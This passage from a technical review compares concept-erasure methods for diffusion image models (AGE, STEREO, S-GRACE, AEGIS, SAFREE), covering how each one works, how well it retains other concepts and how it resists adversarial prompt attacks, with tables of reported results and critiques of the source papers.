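Bui and colleagues compared replacements by erasing one class from each group seven times, using a different replacement each time: a synonym, two related classes, a general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The table shows the results for English springers, alongside invented predictions that extend the earlier two-dimensional example. In this example, the original model predicts $(1, 0.5)$ for "English springer", and the squared distance measures how far each replacement moves that prediction.

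| Replacement | Invented prediction | Squared distance | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A synonym | $(0.98, 0.48)$ | 0.001 | Least damage, but weakest erasure |
| "Clumber spaniel" | $(0.8, 0.1)$ | 0.20 | Good erasure, best retention |
| "Dog" | $(0.5, 0.2)$ | 0.34 | Related breeds still suffer |
| Empty prompt | $(0, 0)$ | 1.25 | Full erasure, but related breeds suffer badly |

On their project page, Bui and colleagues compare concepts to points on a spider's web. Replacing one concept with another pulls their points together, which moves the web more if they start farther apart. This comparison fits most of the results. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt, and the best replacement in every group was a closely related concept that was not a synonym. "Moving van" and "school bus" both worked well as replacements for "garbage truck".

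The result for "dog" is more surprising, since many methods replace a target with its broader category. One possible reason is that an average dog lacks features that spaniels share, so moving the springer towards it also weakens those features in other spaniels. General categories also weakened erasure, though Bui and colleagues call this effect small. They give detection scores of 83% for garbage trucks replaced with "truck", 91% for French horns and 78% for cassette players. These are probably reductions in detection, which is what the accompanying charts show, since detection rates that high after erasure would mean the method had failed.

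In *SELECT*, an independent test, Zhang and colleagues erased ten concepts with five types of replacement and kept everything else the same. Replacements that overlapped with the target erased it least, and distant ones did the most damage to other concepts. Siblings that share the target's category but not its defining features gave the best balance. The team then paired these replacements with a retain set of the remaining siblings and tested them in SPEED, the method that confines updates to the null space of the retained concepts. Across nine objects, a classifier recognised the target in 45.94% of images when the replacement was the empty prompt, but in 0.50% with the selected siblings. Recognition of neighbouring concepts improved slightly, from 91.36% to 92.53%.

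### How AGE searches for a replacement

AGE automates the choice. With $c_r$ as the replacement concept (which the AGE paper calls the "target"), Bui and colleagues solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{c_e}\max_{c_r\in\mathcal{C}}\Big[\underbrace{\|\epsilon_\theta(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_r)\|_2^2}_{\text{replacement term}}+\lambda\underbrace{\|\epsilon_\theta(c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_r)\|_2^2}_{\text{retention term}}\Big].$$

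The expectation is over the concepts to erase. Training moves the target's prediction towards that of $c_r$ and also keeps the prediction for $c_r$ itself unchanged. In adversarial preservation, the search chose only what to protect.

According to Bui and colleagues, maximising the replacement term should rule out synonyms, because a synonym gives almost the same prediction as the target. They expect maximising the retention term to find a concept that the update disturbs, and since damage is local, that concept should be close to the target. Together, the two terms should select a closely related concept that isn't a synonym.

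The springer example shows that this works only part of the time. At the first step, the edited model is identical to the original, so the retention term is zero for every candidate. The choice therefore depends only on the replacement term, which favours more distant candidates: the empty prompt scores 1.25, the Clumber spaniel 0.20 and the synonym 0.001. At this stage, only the shortlist of candidates keeps the replacement close to the target.

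Later in training, the search can even select a synonym, because the replacement term measures distance from the edited model's current prediction. Suppose training has moved both "English springer" and its synonym to the Clumber spaniel's position, $(0.8, 0.1)$, and left the Clumber spaniel itself unchanged. The Clumber spaniel now scores 0 on both terms. The synonym's original prediction was $(0.98, 0.48)$, so it scores about 0.18 on each term and 0.35 in total with $\lambda=1$. The search therefore selects the synonym, and the next update moves the springer back towards its original appearance. In this example, the only reliable way to prevent the search from selecting synonyms is to exclude them from the vocabulary.

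AGE starts with equal weights on the 100 vocabulary entries closest to the target. It stores each target's weights between model updates and takes one search step, with a learning rate of 0.001, before each update. It uses the Gumbel-Softmax function at a temperature of 0.1, so the replacement is a mixture dominated by a few entries. Mixing embeddings does not always mix images smoothly. When Bui and colleagues gradually moved an embedding from "English springer" to "church", the images also changed gradually, but when they moved it from "English springer" to "Border collie", the images changed abruptly between 40% and 50% of the way.

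For nudity, the search found concepts such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". These were closer to "feet" than to more sensitive body parts, which may explain why feet remained more common in the images.

### How λ and the vocabulary affect the balance

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 2 steadily improved retention and weakened erasure, as one would expect from a heavier retention penalty. But in AGE, $\lambda$ also affects the search. A higher value favours concepts that the update has disturbed over concepts far from the edited model's current prediction. Raising the temperature, which spreads the replacement over more entries, worsened retention and had no clear effect on erasure.

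Both papers tested several vocabularies while erasing five Imagenette classes, and the choice of vocabulary had a large effect. The table gives the share of images for which the classifier's top prediction was not the erased class, then the share for which it was the correct retained class.

| Vocabulary | Erased, adversarial preservation | Erased, AGE | Retained, adversarial preservation | Retained, AGE |
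|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 common English words | 98.72% | 93.48% | 63.80% | 66.88% |
| CLIP's tokens | 97.88% | 93.40% | 69.24% | 69.96% |
| ImageNet classes | not tested | 97.08% | not tested | 80.84% |
| List written by ChatGPT | not tested | 83.60% | not tested | 80.92% |

If both papers used the same five classes, as seems likely, AGE retains only slightly more than adversarial preservation when the vocabulary is the same, and it erases about 5 points less. Most of its gain in retention appears only with the ImageNet vocabulary and ChatGPT's list, and it erases much less with ChatGPT's list. Bui and colleagues therefore use the ImageNet vocabulary for their main object experiments. That vocabulary includes the retained classes they test, so the search may protect some of them directly. Adversarial preservation might also benefit from a different vocabulary, since Bui and colleagues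 write on its project page that a better-chosen one can improve the method.

Near-synonyms in the search vocabulary can undermine erasure. With ChatGPT's list, the search for "church" found "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the model continued to draw churches. The target was absent from the classifier's top five guesses for only 41.84% of images with ChatGPT's list, compared with 93.48% with the ImageNet vocabulary. ImageNet's classes are meant to be distinct, so they include few synonyms.

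Erasing more concepts makes it harder to balance erasure and retention. Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive classes at once and tested retention on 75 others, a third of them chosen to resemble the erased ones. With the ImageNet vocabulary, AGE retained more than ESD (74.7% against 56.3%) but erased less (84.7% against 90.6%). With the common English words, it retained 57.1% and erased 91.2%, both close to ESD's results.

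### Results on objects, nudity and styles

The main experiments in both papers use ordinary prompts, not optimised ones, so they support claims about retention but not about robustness to attack. How adversarial preservation fares under attack needs separate tests.

To test object erasure, the researchers ran four experiments, each erasing five Imagenette classes and retaining the other five. The next table gives the average results, based on the classifier's top prediction for each image. MACE, one of the comparison methods, combines a closed-form edit with small trained modules for each target.

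| Method | Erased | Retained | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 78.0% | 16.1 | 26.4 |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% | 17.9 | 24.5 |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% | 19.1 | 21.4 |
| MACE | 99.3% | 47.4% | 16.9 | 24.9 |
| Adversarial preservation | 98.6% | 55.2% | 16.3 | 26.1 |
| AGE | 98.1% | 73.6% | 16.1 | 26.0 |

AGE's retention is 18.4 points higher than adversarial preservation's and only 4.4 points below the original model's, while the two methods erase almost equally well. FID and CLIP score barely reflect the difference in retention. The AGE paper claims the best CLIP score of the erasure methods, but in its table adversarial preservation scores 0.1 higher. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AGE's advantage over ESD was smaller, with AGE retaining 62.45% and ESD 53.54%. None of these tests covers objects that often appear alongside the target.

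For nudity, the researchers generated 4,703 images from I2P prompts and counted those in which a detector found exposed body parts. At a higher threshold, only detections with higher confidence count.

| Detector threshold | Adversarial preservation | AGE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.64% | 5.06% |
| 0.5 | 1.70% | 1.53% |
| 0.7 | 0.40% | 0.32% |
| 0.8 | 0.06% | 0.04% |

Adversarial preservation is clearly better than AGE at a threshold of 0.3, by about 67 images, although the AGE paper describes AGE's advantage as consistent across thresholds. AGE leads by about 8 images at 0.5, 4 at 0.7 and 1 at 0.8. Its gain in image quality is clearer, with an FID of 14.20 against 15.52.

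For styles, each experiment erased one of five names (four artists and a manga series) and retained the rest. Adversarial preservation erased more by CLIP score, where lower is better on prompts for the erased style (21.57 against AGE's 22.44). AGE scored higher on the retained styles (30.45 against 30.13), which means it preserved them better. Both differences are small compared with the variation between images. Bui and colleagues also used LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, to compare the edited model's images with the original model's. By this measure, AGE changed the erased style slightly more (0.80 against 0.78) and the retained ones slightly less (0.44 against 0.47).

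AGE was the least effective method at erasing objects when prompts used a synonym, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck". The classifier's top prediction was something other than the erased class in 78.8% of images, compared with 91.5% for ESD and 98.1% for MACE. But AGE also preserved synonyms of the retained objects best, at 55.4%, close to the original model's 58.5%. Both results may occur because AGE replaces the target with a nearby concept, which changes neighbouring prompts less, including some that should have changed.

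## Have later methods found a better worst case to train on?

STEREO, S-GRACE and AEGIS return to searching for inputs that make the model generate the erased concept again, as AdvUnlearn and RACE do. STEREO completes its search before the final erasure begins. S-GRACE guides the search with the text encoder, which reduces the computation it needs. AEGIS adds a second search, for the training target.

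### STEREO: search first, erase once

AdvUnlearn and RACE update the same weights after every adversarial search. In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue that this creates a conflict, because the model has to resist a growing number of adversarial prompts and still draw everything else well. They also argue that these searches miss parts of the embedding space, and that the methods either protect harmless concepts too weakly or, like AdvUnlearn, need a curated list of prompts.

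STEREO works in two stages. The first alternates between erasing the target and searching for an embedding that brings it back. Each erasure is meant to block the embeddings found so far, so the next search has to find a different one. The second stage returns to the original weights and fine-tunes them once against all the embeddings found in the first.

The second stage builds on compositional guidance, which combines several concepts in one noise prediction:

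$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\sum_j \eta_j\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_j,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)]$$

The weight $\eta_j$ steers the image towards concept $c_j$ when positive and away from it when negative. The ESD goal is the special case with a single concept and a negative weight. STEREO steers away from the adversarial embeddings and adds an anchor concept to preserve image quality.

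In the two-dimensional example, an anchor can reduce how much the model has to change. Suppose the original model predicts $(0.9, 0.4)$ and $(0.7, 0.8)$ for two adversarial embeddings and $(0.5, 0.2)$ for the anchor. With a weight of $-0.5$ on each adversarial embedding, the goal is $(-0.8, -0.6)$. Adding the anchor with a weight of 1 moves the goal to $(-0.3, -0.4)$. The squared distance between the goal and the original model's prediction for the target, $(1, 0.5)$, falls from 4.45 to 2.5.

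Separating STEREO's stages likely has two advantages. The second stage takes only the list of embeddings from the first, so damage from the first stage cannot reach the final model. It also erases against all the embeddings together, so blocking one is less likely to unblock another. However, STEREO does not search the final model for weaknesses, so it would miss any that first appear in the second stage.

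Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, introduced S-GRACE and compared it with earlier methods. For nudity, they report these attack success rates, CLIP scores and FIDs:

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | not given | 31.34 | 14.05 |
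| AdvUnlearn | 16.90% | 19.72% | 21.13% | 57.75% | 29.30 | 15.04 |
| RACE | 19.72% | 49.00% | 47.00% | 71.13% | 29.42 | 16.05 |
| STEREO | 7.75% | 29.58% | 30.99% | 5.63% | 30.23 | 15.70 |
| S-GRACE | 5.63% | 14.79% | 12.68% | 59.86% | 29.44 | 15.01 |

CCE learns a new embedding from pictures of the target and needs access to the model's weights. Of the four methods, only STEREO resists it. Yin and colleagues explain that STEREO trains on embeddings produced by CCE, so this test repeats the attack from training. STEREO does worse than AdvUnlearn against UnlearnDiffAtk, so resistance to one attack evidently does not guarantee resistance to the other. CCE has more freedom in principle, but it learns one embedding for the whole concept, while UnlearnDiffAtk adapts its additions to each prompt.

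For nudity, STEREO keeps the best CLIP score of the four defences, although its FID rises by 1.65. For Van Gogh, none of the three text attacks succeeded against STEREO, but its FID of 16.19 was the highest, and therefore worst, in the comparison. S-GRACE also held all three attacks to 0%, with an FID of 13.87. Nguyen and colleagues found that STEREO withstood CCE after erasing garbage trucks, but that image quality fell. Yin and colleagues report that a STEREO run takes 40 minutes, the same as ESD, and that the search takes 33 of those minutes.

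### S-GRACE: a cheaper search with CLIP's help

The denoising error that RACE's search minimises is defined as an average over all timesteps and noise samples. According to Yin and colleagues, RACE estimates this average from a single sample, kept throughout a search, while AdvUnlearn draws a new sample at each step. They argue that such rough estimates produce poor adversarial embeddings, so a method must choose between a slow search and weak erasure. They treat AdvUnlearn as minimising the same error. Its published attack loss is different, but the argument about sampling applies to either loss.

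To test this, they attacked partly erased ESD models for Van Gogh, nudity and churches. Each search took ten steps, and each version produced 100 embeddings and one image from each. The table gives averages over the three concepts:

| Search | Samples used | CLIP score for the target | Similarity to images from the 100-sample search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new samples per step | 100 | 26.22 | reference |
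| One new sample per step | 10 | 24.97 | 0.644 |
| One sample throughout | 1 | 23.79 | 0.606 |
| One sample, with CLIP guidance | 1 | 24.73 | 0.614 |

Yin and colleagues call the last column a distance but mark higher values as better, so it must be a similarity. The results support the first half of their diagnosis, since searching with more samples finds embeddings that show the target more clearly. But they did not train a defence with the 100-sample search, so the experiment does not show how much the better embeddings would improve robustness.

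S-GRACE keeps the single sample and adds a term that favours embeddings close in meaning to the target:

$$\min_{c'}\;\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\|_2^2+\lambda\big[1-\mathrm{sim}(\mathcal{T}_0(c_e),\mathcal{T}_0(c'))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_0$ is the original CLIP text encoder and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The latent $z_t$ comes from the original model, which can still generate the target. This avoids a weakness in RACE, whose latents come from a model that may no longer be able to generate it.

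The guidance closes about two-fifths of the gap in CLIP score between the 1-sample and 100-sample searches, but it hardly brings the images closer to those of the 100-sample search. The higher score may also be partly circular, because CLIP models supply both the guidance and the score.

### How S-GRACE finds a replacement concept

S-GRACE trains the text encoder, $\mathcal{T}_\theta$, and compares its outputs directly instead of comparing noise predictions. For $P$ adversarial embeddings $c'_i$ and $Q$ anchor prompts $a_j$, it minimises

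$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big[1+\mathrm{sim}\big(\mathcal{T}_0(c_e),\mathcal{T}_\theta(c'_i)\big)+\alpha\Big(1-\mathrm{sim}\big(\mathcal{T}_0(c'_i),\mathcal{T}_\theta(c'_i)\big)\Big)\Big]+\frac{\beta}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\|\mathcal{T}_0(a_j)-\mathcal{T}_\theta(a_j)\|_2^2 .$$

The first similarity pushes each adversarial embedding's encoding away from the target, and the second keeps it near its original encoding. The last term keeps the anchors' encodings unchanged, so the anchors serve as a small retain set.

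The two similarities determine the replacement concept. Let $u$ and $v$ be the original encodings of the target and the adversarial embedding, both scaled to length 1. If the new encoding could point anywhere, the loss would be lowest in the direction $\alpha v-u$, which is the adversarial embedding's meaning with the target's meaning subtracted. Yin and colleagues set $\alpha=1.2$. If $u$ and $v$ had a similarity of 0.9, the new encoding would then have a similarity of 0.15 to $u$ and 0.57 to $v$.

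If $v$ equals $u$, the formula gives $u$ itself as the best direction for $\alpha=1.2$, so the loss would not change that embedding. Guidance that pulls the search too close to the target could therefore weaken the erasure. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk from 12.68% to 37.32%. Yin and colleagues attribute this increase to poorer adversarial embeddings, but the erasure loss could also explain it.

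A full run has four rounds. Each round searches for eight embeddings, taking ten steps on each, and then updates the encoder 50 times. GPT-4 supplies 16 anchor keywords that often appear with the target but are unrelated to it. The four rounds take 320 search steps in total, compared with 30,000 for AdvUnlearn. The encoder updates don't need a pass through the UNet. Yin and colleagues timed a full run at 4 minutes, compared with 72 for RACE and 1,170 for AdvUnlearn.

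In the nudity version, removing CLIP guidance raised the ASR to 73.94%. Removing either the second similarity or the anchors brought the ASR down to 0%, but only because the model no longer produced coherent images (FID rose to 91.12 and 87.27, respectively). Using Llama 3 instead of GPT-4 to write the anchors raised the ASR to 23.94%, with little change in image quality.

### Results on nine concepts

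Yin and colleagues erased eight concepts besides nudity. The table gives ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk, followed by FID. They did not report AdvUnlearn results for three of the concepts.

| Target concept | ASR, AdvUnlearn | ASR, RACE | ASR, S-GRACE | FID, AdvUnlearn | FID, RACE | FID, S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | – | 68.00% | 37.62% | – | 18.94 | 16.00 |
| Illegal activity | – | 80.00% | 73.47% | – | 17.19 | 17.28 |
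| Van Gogh | 2% | 4% | 0% | 14.06 | 15.15 | 13.87 |
| Picasso | – | 10% | 2% | – | 15.38 | 13.43 |
| Church | 6% | 38% | 4% | 14.94 | 19.03 | 15.97 |
| Parachute | 14% | 38% | 0% | 14.85 | 19.93 | 15.79 |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 4% | 0% | 14.62 | 26.13 | 15.84 |
| Tench | 8% | 14% | 2% | 14.21 | 16.96 | 14.61 |

S-GRACE has the lowest ASR in every row, but in several it beats AdvUnlearn by only one prompt in 50. Yin and colleagues took AdvUnlearn figures from the original paper, but two of them don't match it. Zhang and colleagues reported 8% for garbage trucks and 4% for tench. AdvUnlearn preserves image quality better on all four objects, by both FID and CLIP score, so S-GRACE's clearest advantage on objects is speed.

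Violence and illegal activity remain difficult. Yin and colleagues generated images from all the embeddings that S-GRACE found in training and measured how well the images matched a description of the target. The average CLIP score was 27.66 for nudity, but 22.62 for violence and 20.83 for illegal activity, because the embeddings for those two concepts missed the target in every round. Churches and Van Gogh also scored low, but because S-GRACE had almost erased them after two rounds, leaving little for later searches to find. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem with violence and illegal activity in RACE and attributed it to the keywords.

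S-GRACE also works on the larger model SDXL. Training one of SDXL's two text encoders reduced the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 11.33% to 5.42%, while ESD reduced it to 10.27%. But moving the encoder trained to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 to DreamShaper raised the attack success rate from 12.68% to 43.97%, so S-GRACE, like AdvUnlearn, works less well with other UNets.

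Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is heuristic, with no guarantee that its low-compute search approximates the exact one. They also found that the guidance helps less as the number of samples grows. With ten samples, it made images match the target's description better but moved them further from the images from the 100-sample search. The most serious limitation is CCE's 59.86% success rate, which they attribute to its much heavier sampling.

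### AEGIS: searching for the goal

The defences so far search for a worst-case input, then train the model towards a goal fixed by the target's name or by a replacement. *AEGIS* searches for the goal as well. It starts from an experiment with synonyms. After ESD erased "nudity", the noise predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had moved far from the original ones, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" had changed little. The paper's explanation is that one word may lie far from the centre of the wider concept, so reversing that word's direction leaves much of the concept in place.

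AEGIS therefore reverses the direction of a searched embedding, $c_g$, which is meant to lie nearer the centre:

$$\epsilon_{\text{goal}}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_g,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)]$$

The search for $c_g$ minimises

$$\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_g,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t)\|_2^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_g,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_e,t)\|_2^2 ,$$

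which draws the original model's prediction for $c_g$ towards both the edited and the original prediction for the target. The overall objective describes this as maximising the erasure loss. For $\eta=1$ the two descriptions roughly agree, because the closer $c_g$ comes to the edited model's prediction, the further away the reversed goal lies.

In the two-dimensional example, the best position for $c_g$ would be halfway between the two predictions. At first both are $(1, 0.5)$, so the goal is ESD's $(-1, -0.5)$. As the edited prediction moves away, the halfway point moves too, and the goal settles at about $(-0.33, -0.17)$. This reversal is milder than ESD's, which might help preserve image quality but does not explain greater robustness. The real $c_g$ cannot move this freely, because the search changes one token embedding by one small step per iteration. That it reaches the centre of a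 concept is still a hypothesis.

*CoreUnlearn* also constructs the goal, looking for one that erases the target with less change to the model, but it doesn't use an adversary.

### How AEGIS works without retention data

AEGIS trains the UNet for 1,000 iterations, carrying both searched embeddings over from one to the next. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Move $c_g$ one step and compute the new goal.
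2. Move an adversarial prompt $c^*$ one step to reduce AdvUnlearn's attack loss.
3. Compute the gradient $g_e$ of the erasure loss, $\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^*,t)-\epsilon_{\text{goal}}\|_2^2$.
4. Compute the gradient $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$ of the retention penalty, $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$.
5. Combine the gradients and update the weights.

A penalty on distance from the original weights replaces the retain set, so no retain prompt can preserve part of the target concept. Like the earlier bound on weight changes, this penalty treats every weight as equally important.

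The rule for combining the gradients depends on their inner product. If $\langle g_e,g_r\rangle\ge 0$, the erasure step does not take the weights further from the originals, and AEGIS uses $g_e$ alone. Otherwise it uses

$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|_2^2}\,g_r, \qquad 0\le\omega\le1 .$$

Suppose two weights started at $(0, 0)$ and have moved to $(2, 0)$, so the retention gradient is $g_r=(2,0)$, and the erasure gradient is $g_e=(-1,-1)$. Gradient descent on $g_e$ alone would increase both weights, moving the first further from its original value. With $\omega=1$, the combined gradient is $(0,-1)$, so only the second weight moves. The formula removes part of the erasure gradient, although the paper describes this as correcting the retention gradient.

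The inner product of $g_e$ and $\hat g$ is $\|g_e\|_2^2(1-\omega\cos^2\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between $g_e$ and $g_r$. This product is never negative, so for small steps of plain gradient descent the rule can slow erasure but not reverse it. But AEGIS uses Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps follow this geometry only approximately.

The paper's theorem on retention adds little support. One condition is that the penalty's curvature is at least $2/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. At the published rate of $10^{-5}$, that minimum is 200,000, but the curvature of $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$ is 1.

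The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 so that erasure comes first, and it can change by 0.1 whenever the gradients conflict. The paper describes $\omega$ as rising gradually, but the published formula, taken literally, usually raises it when a conflict begins and lowers it while the conflict lasts, because the formula adjusts $\omega$ to reduce the erasure loss.

### What each part of AEGIS contributes

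The paper tests variants on nudity, using UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Version | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AEGIS | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| Without the searched goal | 52.11% | 17.54 | 0.305 |
| COCO retain set instead of the weight penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| Without the gradient rule | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| With $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |

The searched goal accounts for most of the robustness and leaves image quality almost unchanged. A separate experiment supports the robustness claim. Adding the goal to ESD lowered the attack success rate from 76.05% to 26.06%, and adding it to AdvUnlearn lowered the rate from 64.79% to 5.63%.

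The gradient rule improves all three measures. The weight penalty does slightly better than a retain set on FID and CLIP score, and about equally well on ASR, so working without retention data does not measurably hurt AEGIS here. The evidence for a changing $\omega$ is less favourable than the paper suggests. A changing $\omega$ lowers the ASR by 5.6 points, but a fixed one gives a better FID and CLIP score, so the gain in robustness comes with some loss of retention.

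The paper also compares AEGIS with STEREO:

| Target and method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, STEREO | 45.77% | 14.08% | 7.04% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| Nudity, AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 0.303 |
| Church, STEREO | 42% | 28% | 18% | 20.57 | 0.284 |
| Church, AEGIS | 28% | 6% | 8% | 19.06 | 0.305 |

AEGIS leads on every measure for both targets. It also leads for Van Gogh, but that table is less reliable because the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk rates for three consecutive methods reappear exactly for the next three, which looks like a copying error. In the nudity results, AdvUnlearn's ASR of 64.79% matches the UNet version in Zhang and colleagues' paper, but its FID and CLIP score match the text-encoder version, whose ASR was 21.13%. The text-encoder version is the main one, so the comparison makes AdvUnlearn look much weaker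 than it is.

In the nudity results, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AGE 90.14% of the time, compared with 73.24% for ESD, so searching for the replacement concept does not by itself make an erasure robust.

AEGIS is less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where its ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk rises to 26.76% for nudity and 16% for churches. The experiments include no attack like CCE, so they don't show whether AEGIS shares S-GRACE's main weakness.

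### Comparing the three designs

| | STEREO | S-GRACE | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches for | Embeddings that revive the target | Embeddings that revive the target and have a similar CLIP encoding | An adversarial prompt and an embedding that sets the goal |
| When it searches | Repeatedly before the final erasure | In four rounds, for eight embeddings each | One step on each embedding per weight update |
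| What protects other concepts | An anchor concept in the goal | 16 anchor prompts and a link to each embedding's original encoding | Distance from the original weights, with the gradient rule |
| Time, with ESD's time from the same table | 40 minutes (ESD: 40) | 4 minutes (ESD: 40) | 2.01 hours (ESD: 1.01) |

S-GRACE beats STEREO against text attacks on nudity but does much worse than STEREO against CCE. AEGIS also beats STEREO against text attacks. These results don't show whether AEGIS or S-GRACE is better, because neither paper tests both, and STEREO's reported scores vary too much for it to serve as a common reference. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, STEREO's ASR for nudity is 30.99% in Yin and colleagues' table and 14.08% in the AEGIS paper's. For Van Gogh, it is 0% in the first and 30% in the second.

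### Searching beyond the prompt

All three methods search over text embeddings, but an image also depends on the starting noise. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports that defences against adversarial text can leave the target's visual features in the model, where tests that bypass the text can find them.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) extends training to the starting noise, which its method, Adaptive Noise Sampling, chooses adaptively. The method keeps the underlying erasure objective, so researchers can add it to existing methods. Against the Ring-A-Bell attack, it lowered the attack success rate for nudity from 45.68% to 35.55% for ESD and from 1.38% to 0.43% for Receler. The largest drop in percentage points was for adversarial preservation, from 53.13% to 32.38%. With a single random seed, adversarial preservation's failures fell from 107 to 76 out of 200. ESD's fell from 92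 to 80, a drop that could be due to chance.

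## Can erasure resist attack without adversarial training?

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) filters the prompt while the model generates an image, without training or changing any weights. It has no adversarial objective, and adversarial prompts appear only in its tests, though papers often group it with the adversarial defences. If a filter like this resisted attack as well as AdvUnlearn or RACE, the tens of thousands of search steps those methods use would be hard to justify.

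### How SAFREE filters a prompt

The user lists phrases for the target concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$. All their combinations make up a subspace that stands for the target. The matrix

$$P_C = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

projects any vector onto this subspace, and $I-P_C$ gives the part of the vector that lies outside it.

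To find the tokens that carry the target, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the rest, and measures how far that average $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ lies from the subspace:

$$d_i = \|(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\|_2$$

A large $d_i$ means that the prompt moves away from the target when token $i$ is missing. SAFREE flags the token if $d_i$ is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens. It then replaces the flagged embedding $p_i$ with

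$$P_{\mathcal I}(I-P_C)\,p_i ,$$

where $P_{\mathcal I}$ projects onto the space that the prompt's own averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ span. Yoon and colleagues add this projection because embeddings foreign to the prompt damage the image.

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, the target subspace is the first axis, and the prompt has two tokens, $(2,0,1)$ and $(0,3,0)$. Without $(2,0,1)$, the average is $(0,3,0)$, which is 3 from the axis. Without $(0,3,0)$, it is $(2,0,1)$, which is 1 from the axis, so SAFREE flags $(2,0,1)$. Removing the part of this token along the axis leaves $(0,0,1)$, and projecting that onto the space spanned by the prompt's tokens gives $(0.4,0,0.2)$. The target component falls from 2 to 0.4 rather than to 0 because the second projection restores some of it. Yoon and colleagues describe the projected embedding as orthogonal to the target subspace, but the formula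 does not guarantee this.

The flagging rule compares tokens only with others in the same prompt. It can therefore flag tokens in a harmless prompt, and may flag none in a prompt that spreads the target concept evenly over its words. This may be one reason very implicit prompts still get through, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge they do.

SAFREE uses the filtered embedding for only some of the denoising steps. With $p$ as the original prompt embedding and $p_{\text{proj}}$ as the embedding with every token projected, it computes

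$$t' = \gamma\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{proj}})\big), \qquad \gamma=10,$$

and filters at the steps where $t\le\mathrm{round}(t')$. A cosine similarity of 1 gives 5 filtered steps, and a similarity of 0 gives 7.3, which rounds to 7. In the example, treating the two tokens as one long vector gives a similarity of 0.88 and again 5 steps. The number therefore adapts very little. The formula also leaves open whether $t$ counts from the noisy start or from the clean end. Filtering the early steps seems more likely, since they settle the composition of the image.

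SAFREE's last component computes latent features with both the original and the filtered prompt, applies a Fourier transform to each set, and compares the low frequencies, which carry overall structure and colour. The published equation scales down the filtered prompt's values where they are larger. The accompanying text describes the opposite condition, so one of the two must be wrong.

An ablation suggests that these additions matter less than flagging the tokens. P4D prompts succeeded 41.7% of the time with projection alone, 46.1% after Yoon and colleagues limited the number of steps, and 38.4% with full SAFREE. Blanking the flagged tokens instead gave 43.0%. Prompts from MMA-Diffusion, another attack that optimises prompts, succeeded 51.2% of the time with blanking and 58.5% with full SAFREE, though blanking produced slightly worse images.

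### What the filter stops and what it costs

For nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4, Yoon and colleagues report these attack success rates. The I2P row contains ordinary prompts, without an attack.

| Test | Unedited model | ESD | RECE | MACE | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 14.0% | 6.4% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 52.8% | 13.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 75.0% | 38.1% | 14.6% | 38.4% |
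| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 76.1% | 65.5% | 17.6% | 28.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 87.3% | 67.5% | 18.3% | 58.5% |

SAFREE does much better than ESD in every row, without training. MACE does better still, but it lowers the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.3 to 29.4, while SAFREE lowers it to 31.1. More than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still work against SAFREE.

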